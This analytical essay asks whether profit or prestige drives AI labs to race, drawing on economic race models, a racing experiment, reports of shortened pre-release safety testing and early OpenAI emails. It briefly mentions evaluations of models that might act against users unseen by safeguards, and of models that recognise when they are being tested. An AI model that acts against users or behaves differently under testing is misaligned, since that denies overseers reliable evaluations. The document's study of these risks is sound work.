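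Workers' control could preserve the incentive to increase sales or weaken it, depending on how the gains are shared. The World Socialist Web Site calls for expropriating the technology companies and running them as public utilities under workers' control, with the gains going into a shorter working week at full pay. If those gains had to come from the labs' own sales, their workers would have a reason to want more sales. If society shared out the gains from all industries, that incentive would be much weaker.

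Schneier on Security goes furthest, proposing to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories. Congress would oversee the research, while local or regional utilities would run the computers and charge for their use. Scientists would cooperate instead of training rival models at separate companies, and the public would limit the computing power used for training according to its costs and benefits. Staff would give up their shares and earn civil-service pay. Anyone who wanted more could leave for a private lab, if any still paid better. Those who stayed would care less about money but might care just as much about being first.

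## Race models and experiments: must the prize be money?

Whether civil servants at a national laboratory would still rush depends on what it takes to start a race. Economists and philosophers have studied this with mathematical models in which teams trade safety for speed, each doing the best it can given what the others do. These models can't establish why real labs hurry, but we can use them to see which assumptions the hurry depends on. In most of them, the prize doesn't have to be money.

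### How a small lead becomes a risk

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

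A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up has two options:

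- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI works with probability s, so this is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up.
- **Overtake.** The runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under s − d. It then wins, and its AI works with probability of about s − d, so this is worth about s − d.

The runner-up stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = d/e when d is less than e, and full safety otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

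With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. If enmity rises to 1, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The risk increases because the teams mind losing more, while their skill and natural carefulness stay the same.

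Adding teams also raises the risk of disaster, because the top two are usually closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, a race between two teams ends in disaster 80% of the time, and a race between five teams 90% of the time. If none of the teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, those figures would be 70% and 88%, since a close runner-up wouldn't know how close it was. These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how much safety a real lab has to give up to gain a week.

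### Where enmity comes from

Armstrong and colleagues define enmity without saying where it comes from. Three pairs of rivals could have the same enmity, 0.5, for different reasons. Two companies would each lose half the value of their business if the other won, two charities each think the other would put AI in the service of the wrong people, and two founders can't stand each other. If the leader in each pair is ahead by 0.2, all three leaders choose a safety level of 0.4, so an outsider who saw only their precautions couldn't tell the pairs apart. The formula fits the commercial explanation and the one based on prestige and belief equally well.

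It does suggest that profit is an especially strong source of enmity. A company that cares only about its own profits and expects the winner to get the whole market would earn nothing if a rival won and nothing after a disaster. Its enmity would therefore be 1, the highest value that Armstrong and colleagues consider. A founder who thinks a disaster would kill everyone she knows would have an enmity of 1 only if she thought a rival's success would be just as bad. Some people may believe that about their competitors, but ordinary dislike is much weaker.

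A large prize isn't enough to start a race in this model. If two companies agreed to share all their profits equally, neither would have a financial reason to hurry, even with a trillion dollars at stake, because each would earn the same whoever won.

Under the formula, how much public ownership would improve safety also depends on how much of the enmity comes from money. Suppose enmity is 0.5, with 0.3 from money and 0.2 from personal rivalry. With a lead of 0.2, removing the money would bring the leader up to full safety. If 0.2 came from money and 0.3 from rivalry, removing the money would raise safety from 0.4 to about 0.67, a big improvement that would still leave a one-in-three chance of disaster.

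### When one lab wants to win more than the others

Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same enmity, but real labs presumably differ in how much they want to win. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies developers who value victory differently. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions improve a developer's odds of winning, but the loosest restrictions chosen by any developer determine the chance of a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

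A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions until it matches that rival. All the developers end up equally loose, and the one that most wants to win determines how strict they can all be.

If that is right, four labs that want a moderate profit and one founder who badly wants glory will all be as reckless as the founder makes them. Turning the four companies into charities wouldn't help, and a single investor-driven company could make four charities just as reckless. But this result assumes that only the least careful lab affects the danger. If each lab adds its own risk, a careful lab makes the world a bit safer, and changing the owner of one lab could help somewhat.

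Polborn also finds that if a small technical edge almost always decides who wins, every developer drops all restraint, even when winning is worth very little compared with avoiding the catastrophe. Prestige could therefore be enough of a prize. His opening example, the American atomic bomb project, had no commercial prize. The physicist Arthur Compton said he would stop if the chance of a bomb vaporizing the earth was more than about three in a million. The project went on because the calculations came out slightly lower, a degree of precision Polborn calls "pure fantasy".

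### Splitting the industry among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger share of them to speed. Intuitively, a lone firm gains from speed only by getting AGI sooner, while one of five firms can also use it to beat the other four to the prize.

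When more than a certain number of firms compete, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still spend billions building it, whether or not the executive owns shares.

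In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also lowers the risk of doom because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but with many firms it raises the risk. So if a lab raises enough money to stop worrying about its bills, whether that makes it safer may depend on how many rivals it has.

The three economists also find that a government project could help by encouraging private rivals to be more cautious. But they assume the project is designed to put safety first, which is the point in dispute, so the finding does little to support non-commercial control.

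Polborn's earlier model gives the opposite answer on the number of competitors. In that model, the danger is typically greatest with two rivals, because in a crowded field a small loosening of the rules is less likely to change who wins. He co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement comes from their assumptions. The earlier model assumes that restraint uses no resources and that only the loosest developer matters. Anyone using these results to argue for breaking up or merging labs would first have to show which assumptions fit the industry.

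### Two profit-seekers who can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the prize is money. Two profit-maximizing firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety research.

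A firm's profit grows with its own progress at rate α and shrinks with its rival's progress at a smaller rate β. Safety research moves at speed g, where 1 is a firm's top speed. If both firms slow down to g, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β) of profit growth. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh prove that firms' behaviour changes at these two values. In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so slowing together costs each firm 0.5 and slowing alone costs 1.

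| Disaster rate when racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Both pace; racing regardless is no longer stable |

In the middle range, the danger is high enough that the firms gain by slowing together, but too low for either to gain by slowing alone. At a disaster rate of 0.9, for example, each firm's future profits are worth about 0.40 times its starting profit if both pace and 0.34 times if both race, so each would prefer that both pace. But if one firm expects the other to race whatever happens, it does best by racing too.

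This result counts against the claim that competition must force profit-seeking companies to be reckless. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit and no law restrains them, yet they can still slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same economists, has a similar result for firms that can't restart once they stop. If the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rival did.

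But the disaster in these models destroys the firms' own profits, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful that they wouldn't have if it harmed only outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms which counted harm to society would find it easier to slow down, so the externality argument still holds. They also find that patient firms pace themselves more readily than impatient ones. A lab that urgently needs sales presumably acts like an impatient firm, which fits the idea that revenue pressure makes labs hurry.

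Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that hides its best models before releasing them can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of risk, the firms can then keep pacing only if the delay before release is short. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But their teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so each can respond if the other speeds up. Real labs also keep making new decisions, so the newer result is more relevant to them.

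### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the separate parts of the pressure to race. In the paper's model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs finish this period in 18 months if they race. They would take 69 months if a common rule held them all to the same research effort, set to maximize their joint profits.

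Gan calculates how much safer another month of delay would have to make the world before a lab would accept it. For a racing lab, the month would have to cut the cumulative hazard by 8.3%. For example, if the chance of avoiding a catastrophe was 25%, the extra month would have to raise it to about 27%.

| Source of pressure | Size, % a month | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | The lab would rather have its payoff sooner |
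| Hazard externality | 0.50 | The lab ignores what a catastrophe would cost its two rivals |
| Contest | 7.5 | A head start improves the lab's odds of winning the prize |

The contest makes up nine-tenths of the total. Its share of the risk is harder to state because the forces multiply each other, so the share depends on which force is removed first. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when labs race, 12% without the contest, and 6% under the common rule. Removing the contest first therefore closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if Gan first makes each lab count the losses it would impose on its rivals, the risk drops to 33% with the contest still running, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

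These shares depend heavily on how dangerous AI is, so someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can't consistently use the 91% figure to blame competition. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average falls to 44%. Below about 12%, the contest explains none of the racing under Gan's method, because the other two forces alone would make labs race that fast. Surveys of AI researchers put the risk at 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

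Gan's calculation doesn't establish that the prize is commercial, as he describes it. He assumes that labs put half their computing power into research, works out how much pressure it would take to make them do so, subtracts the other two parts and attributes the remaining 7.5% to the contest. If labs also hurry because they want fame, dislike a rival or believe that people will die if they delay, the 7.5% includes the effect of those motives too.

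In this model, a profit-seeking developer with no rivals would move very slowly. The common rule maximizes the labs' joint profits, so a single profit-maximizing owner of all three labs would choose the same 69 months. This favours public ownership of the whole industry over public ownership of one lab, but a private monopoly would do equally well. Gan leaves out harm to the public, so the monopoly would probably still go faster than the public would like.

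If only one lab slowed to the common rule's pace, its rivals would slow down a little and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. More labs make the race worse, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found. The risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five.

### What people did in a laboratory race

Modelers assume that people respond optimally to incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 participants online and used the decisions of 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other company, and in every round both chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half.

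| Player's choice | Pay if the rival chooses Safe | Pay if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, someone who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

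People played almost equally safely with a maximum of 90% and a maximum of 60%. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90%. Participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation.

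The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. When the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

Being behind mattered less than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. That result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish cause and effect.

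The experiment can't show whether being behind mattered more than the money, because the prize was 100 units in every group. Players who were behind were also about to miss out on the prize, so even a player who cared only about money had good reason to watch the other player's position. In a nine-round game where both players always chose Safe, each would get 59 units. A player who switched to Unsafe once would win the whole prize and expect about 99 units, even in the group with the highest risk.

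Players with no investors or mission still copied a stranger's risky choices, which makes it more plausible that a race can spread from one lab to another without unusual founders. But a lab usually can't see whether its rival has skipped a test, whereas these players saw every move. They also risked only their own winnings, so the game had no equivalent of harm to the public. And a company's decisions pass through managers, lawyers and safety staff, who might stop a hasty reaction or add to the pressure.

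### Separating money from prestige

A better experiment would vary the prize while keeping the race the same. The organizers could recruit AI researchers at a conference, since people care more about winning in front of peers than in front of strangers online. They could then assign pairs at random to four groups.

| | Nobody learns who won | Organizers announce the winners by name |
|---|---|---|
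| Both players get 50 units | No prize | Prestige only |
| The winner gets 100 units | Money only | Money and prestige |

Researchers comparing money with prestige as the prize would have to drop the extra pay for each Unsafe round, or everyone would have a financial reason to choose Unsafe. A setback should also cost a charity a fixed donation instead of wiping out the player's winnings. Otherwise, players competing for money would have more to lose from a setback than players competing for prestige, and nobody would be risking harm to outsiders.

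If money drives corner-cutting, Unsafe choices should be common in the bottom row and rare in the top one. If prestige drives it, they should be common in the right-hand column, whether or not the winner gets more money. Frequent Unsafe choices in the group with no prize would suggest that people simply like winning, or that they didn't understand the rules. To reliably detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation, the organizers would need roughly 140 people in each group, and probably more because partners influence each other.

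Public recognition can lead to a better job, so some people competing for prestige might be thinking of their salaries. Announcing the winners only to the people in the room would reduce this problem but not remove it. A fifth group could test the "better us than them" motive. Its players would get equal pay and no publicity, but they would know that the organizers would give money to a cause they opposed if their rival won.

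## Whether commercial pressure has shortened safety testing

Nobody can repeat a real launch under different commercial incentives, so the evidence on actual labs has to come from past launches. The most useful figure is how long testers had with a model before its release. Most of the known figures concern OpenAI, because its testers have talked to reporters several times. Other labs may have rushed testing just as much without their testers talking to reporters.

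### From six months to a few days

Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in March 2023. Windows Central reports that they found dangerous capabilities two months into testing. They would probably have missed these capabilities in a one-week test.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to the White House that it would test new models rigorously. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had since tested GPT-4o in a single week. Three people told the Post that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

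A representative of the testing team gave a more favourable account. He said a week was enough to finish the tests, though the schedule was tight. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed, and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. It also warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time for the review.

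The fallback shows that OpenAI's leaders were prepared to change the model, but apparently not the launch date. Whether that counts as cutting corners is debatable, since the tests took place and the staff who complained had expected the model to pass. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

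That September, METR had about ten days to test o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and couldn't confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. Stopping early can make a model look safer than it is, because its first score is often too low. Testers need time to write a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and to find out whether each failure comes from the model or from a bug in their own setup.

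In April 2025, nine months after OpenAI's promise of more time appeared in the Post, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting just days with a new model, o3. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the report had eight sources, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. METR also had o3 for a relatively short time and tried only simple scaffolds. It expected more effort to improve the model's performance, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

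Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the complaint that best fits the definition of corner-cutting, which is that OpenAI fell short of its own testing commitment. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models. Testers would train a copy further on dangerous material, such as research on making a virus more transmissible, to find out how much it could help a determined criminal. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such tests, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. This reply addresses industry norms but not whether OpenAI kept its commitment.

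A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends, and then released a different version. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Google and xAI have drawn criticism for publishing safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its report about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks later. OpenAI has also published late. Its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 12 weeks after the model's launch.

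| Launch | Known testing time | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Up to six months | At launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | 12 weeks later |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | About ten days for METR | At launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Not public | Three weeks later |
| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers | At launch |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Not public | Six weeks later |

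A late safety report is weak evidence that testing was cut short. OpenAI published o3's report on time even though its evaluation was hurried, and Google may have tested Gemini thoroughly before writing its report. Late reports are still harmful because people use the model for weeks before outsiders can judge whether the testing was adequate.

OpenAI's main reply on o3 was that automation had made its tests faster. This is a good answer for tests that a program can grade as well as people can. If people need five minutes to grade each of 10,000 answers, ten graders would be busy for about two weeks, while a program could finish overnight. Automation helps much less when testers have to invent new ways of getting a model to misbehave, or watch novices attempt a laboratory problem with the model's help. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good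 balance between speed and thoroughness, but one of the people testing o3 called the hurry "a recipe for disaster".

The fall in testing time from six months to a few days probably exaggerates the change, since GPT-4's testers presumably spent part of their time working out how to test such a model. But automation can't explain why METR wanted to do more work on o3 than it had time for.

### What outside testers get in 2026

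By July 2026, some outside testers had only days to test new models, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The article gives no figures for individual labs, so we can't tell whether the labs that most need money give testers the least time.

Testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage, so they can't make up for a short testing period by running tests faster. If a thorough evaluation takes 20,000 runs and the cap is 2,000 a day, a team with four days could complete only 8,000 of them.

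Some problems in safety testing, such as models that recognise tests and the rising cost of good tests, have nothing to do with launch dates. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. Delaying a launch by a month would give Canal more time but wouldn't make the flaws cheaper.

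Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says outside evaluators get short test periods and limited access because labs let them in voluntarily. Evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate. If he is correct, a legal right of access would help whether labs are rushing for profit or prestige.

Government pressure reportedly led OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute that autumn. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the institute wouldn't get new models from either company to test. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so an observer could easily have blamed commercial pressure. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*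 (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with the institute before release, and had now changed its mind.

More time doesn't help much if a lab restricts what testers can examine. Apollo Research is running a pilot with OpenAI to find out whether the company's models might act against users and whether its safeguards would detect it. The pilot lasts four months, which is long by current standards. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI has narrowed the work so much that Apollo may not be able to reach a conclusion.

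Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, thinks launch is no longer the important barrier, because models can do harm before it. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was a failure during internal work that had no launch date. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said at a briefing that models inside the labs haven't necessarily been through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

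### What staff and former staff blame

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February, said he had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. Both men blamed a focus on products, which suggests a commercial motive, but a founder can want to launch products for reasons other than income.

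Three weeks after the GPT-4o launch, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that special governance structures aren't enough to change this. The letter doesn't say that profit makes labs careless, though people often cite it as testimony for that claim. Its signatories were writing about secrecy and asking for the right to criticise their employers, and they didn't say that anyone had shortened a test to make money.

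Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, commented on the shorter tests in 2025. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, he said that no law makes the companies tell the public what their models can do and that "they're all in a rush," but he gave no reason for the rush.

Adler gave the clearest explanation in an interview, *The State of AI Safety with Steven Adler* (Frazier and Adler, 2025). He said that every lab would choose different safety practices if competitors weren't close behind. A lab looks for precautions that seem effective enough and won't make it lose its lead, because its leaders think that losing the lead means losing their influence over how AI turns out. He calls this "regretful racing", in which each lab might prefer to slow down but can control only itself. This resembles the race models, with influence as the prize.

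Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly believed that his colleagues there understood the risks but raced because they thought no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that it would have to, because people under pressure to race skip steps (*Scoop*, 2026). His account is therefore testimony about motives and a prediction about safety work, and it includes no example of a test that Anthropic cut.

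Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, responded to Coxon in a personal capacity. He said companies keep building a technology they consider dangerous because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Of these people, only Marks gave both reasons, and he didn't say which mattered more.

Huamani (2026) reports that Anthropic says it puts safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. The company's six-week delay to its next model is consistent with that statement. Amodei may extend the delay past January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

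### Who might be biased

People who join a lab's safety team usually fear AI more than their colleagues do, and those who resign in protest are probably the most worried of all, so they may consider a deadline reckless that a colleague would find ordinary. Leike was also unhappy because he thought his own field was losing out to products. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. Kokotajlo now runs a group that forecasts rapid and dangerous progress in AI, so evidence of a rush supports his work.

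Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compares the 2024 letter to a Rorschach test, in which readers see whatever they already believed about the AI safety movement. The comparison is fair because the letter doesn't describe any particular launch. It applies less well to the GPT-4o story, because an OpenAI representative confirmed that the tests took one week.

Current and former employees who hold shares in a company gain when it looks safe, so money mostly biases them against criticising it. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, which makes his criticism of it more credible. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so in principle he gains if Anthropic does badly, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly. However, he had been at Anthropic for only four months and may have missed a good deal.

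Outside testers have mixed incentives. Longer test periods would give them more work and influence, so we should expect them to ask for more time whether or not they need it. But they could lose access if they annoy a lab, which may be why so many of them speak anonymously. Anonymous testers can reliably describe their own deadlines, but they are much less reliable about why executives chose those deadlines, because testers seldom attend the meetings where executives decide.

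OpenAI's spokespeople have an interest in saying the tests were adequate. The representative who spoke to the Post about GPT-4o is more credible than most, because he defended the tests but also admitted that the process had been bad and that his team never wanted to repeat it.

### Money, a rival's launch or pride

There is strong evidence that OpenAI shortened tests to meet launch dates. It is much less clear why those dates were so important, and the reason may differ between launches.

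OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests that its leaders wanted to get ahead of Google. They may have hoped to win customers or impress investors, or they may simply have wanted to beat a rival. The Post did not report a sales target or a funding deadline. The case therefore supports competition as an explanation, but it does not establish a profit motive.

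The o3 launch has the most direct link to sales. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes one tester as saying, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." If this is right, customer demand was pushing OpenAI to release the model before the testers had finished. But this is one tester's opinion, and people familiar with the work also said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Google, Meta and xAI.

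OpenAI probably wasn't short of cash when it released o3. Investors valued it at $300 billion at the time, so it could presumably have raised enough to cover a few weeks' delay. Revenue pressure is therefore an unlikely reason for shortening the tests, which leaves the hope of growth, the wish to beat rivals, or both. Critics can attribute nearly any of the company's decisions from that month to money. When OpenAI changed its safety framework to stop testing for persuasion risks before release, one critic told Fortune (2025) that the company might simply be chasing revenue, while another researcher thought the change reasonable because such tests are difficult.

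Google could fund its AI work from advertising, so a need for sales can't explain its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it also has a search business to defend, and fear of losing that business would count as commercial pressure. xAI's late report on Grok 4 is harder to explain. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI is an obvious possible reason, but publishing test results doesn't take long once a lab has them. A lab that waits six weeks to publish them may just not care much about doing so, whatever its reason for hurrying.

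In July 2026, Axios described American labs racing to get models to market while outside testers got less time. Commercial pressure would explain this reasonably well, but charities competing to publish first could give testers just as little time.

In these cases, competition explains more of the known facts than a need for money does. Supporters of the commercial view can fairly reply that labs compete mainly for customers and capital, so the pressure a rival's launch date puts on safety testing is itself commercial. The launch records are consistent with this view but don't confirm it, because nobody outside the companies has seen what the executives expected to lose by waiting.

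### Records that could separate the causes

For each model, a useful record would give the day the lab finished the version it launched, the day each group of testers got access, the launch date planned at that point, and every later change to the plan. It would also list the tests the lab planned and the ones it completed. Researchers could then compare these records with rivals' launch dates and each lab's sales and funding rounds.

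Suppose researchers found that testers usually get 20 days, but only 12 when a rival is about to launch. If test periods had a standard deviation of about ten days, roughly 25 launches of each kind would be enough to detect that difference reliably. This would show that competition shortens tests. To test whether money is the cause, researchers could compare Google with labs that have to sell or raise money to survive. If testers at both lost eight days, the need for sales would be a poor explanation. Pressure from investors would be a good explanation if OpenAI's testers lost time before funding rounds when no rival was about to launch.

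Changes to a lab's launch plan matter because the lab can't react to a rival's launch it doesn't know about. If a lab heard of a rival's launch date and moved its own earlier two days later, that would be much better evidence of a reaction than two launches in the same week, which could be a coincidence. Researchers would still want the messages in which managers explained the change.

Counting the days between the start of testing and launch would not fully measure a model's safety testing. OpenAI says it first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group, partly to test its safeguards on real users, so testing continued between the limited release and the wider one. The length of testing also would not show whether the safeguards were good enough to justify a launch. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, evaluators had already found the danger, and the company had rated the model's cybersecurity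 risk as critical, according to Fortune (2026).

A November 2026 proposal would produce some of the missing dates. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that labs file a short fingerprint of each model's exact weights with an auditor, then wait a fixed period before using the model internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. Each filing would set a start date for testing that the lab couldn't later revise, and the rule would cover models that never go on sale. But a compulsory wait would make motives harder to study, because if the law required 30 days, every lab in a hurry would wait exactly 30, whether it was rushing for customers, investors or credit.

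## OpenAI before it had products to sell

Most labs that have launched products needed money and had rivals at the same time, so we can't use their launches to separate the effects of the two pressures. The effects are easier to separate in OpenAI's first years, because from December 2015 to March 2019 it was a charity funded by donations, with no customers, no shareholders and nothing to sell. If the pursuit of profit causes racing, OpenAI should have felt little pressure to race during that period.

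A lawsuit made public an unusually full record of what OpenAI's founders were thinking. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. The case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' emails, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the trial exhibits. The record is patchy because each side picked documents that helped its case, but the founders presumably didn't expect a jury to read what they wrote to each other in 2016.

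### A charity founded to beat Google

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI lab, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, and a month later he described its mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He was pitching to a rich man who already feared DeepMind, so he may have played up the rivalry.

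Altman also tried to keep the profit motive out of the research. He proposed that a foundation own the technology and that researchers earn a salary plus shares in companies backed by Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. They could then get rich without the money depending on what they built. Musk thought this made people's incentives less clear and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, but OpenAI launched as a charity.

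OpenAI's founders were in a hurry even before it had products to sell. In February 2016 Musk pressed the others to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that top researchers would take notice. A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, was telling Musk that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and about eight times as many chips. He also hoped for exclusive access to new hardware from the chip company Cerebras, which he said would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition".

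This is racing, by any reasonable definition. But OpenAI had little safety work to cut, because its systems played video games and practised turning a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, and a tester wouldn't have found much to worry about. These years are therefore a decent test of whether a charity will race, but we can learn little from them about whether it will skip precautions.

One email supports the commercial-pressure view. In December 2016 Musk told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because "Sense of urgency is not as high." This was the impression of one impatient founder and donor, who had admitted that July to having very little time to think about OpenAI. But he was complaining privately and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

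### The price of keeping up

At first the founders didn't expect computers to be the main cost. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large clusters of computers helped but played "a less important role". He had changed his mind by June 2017.

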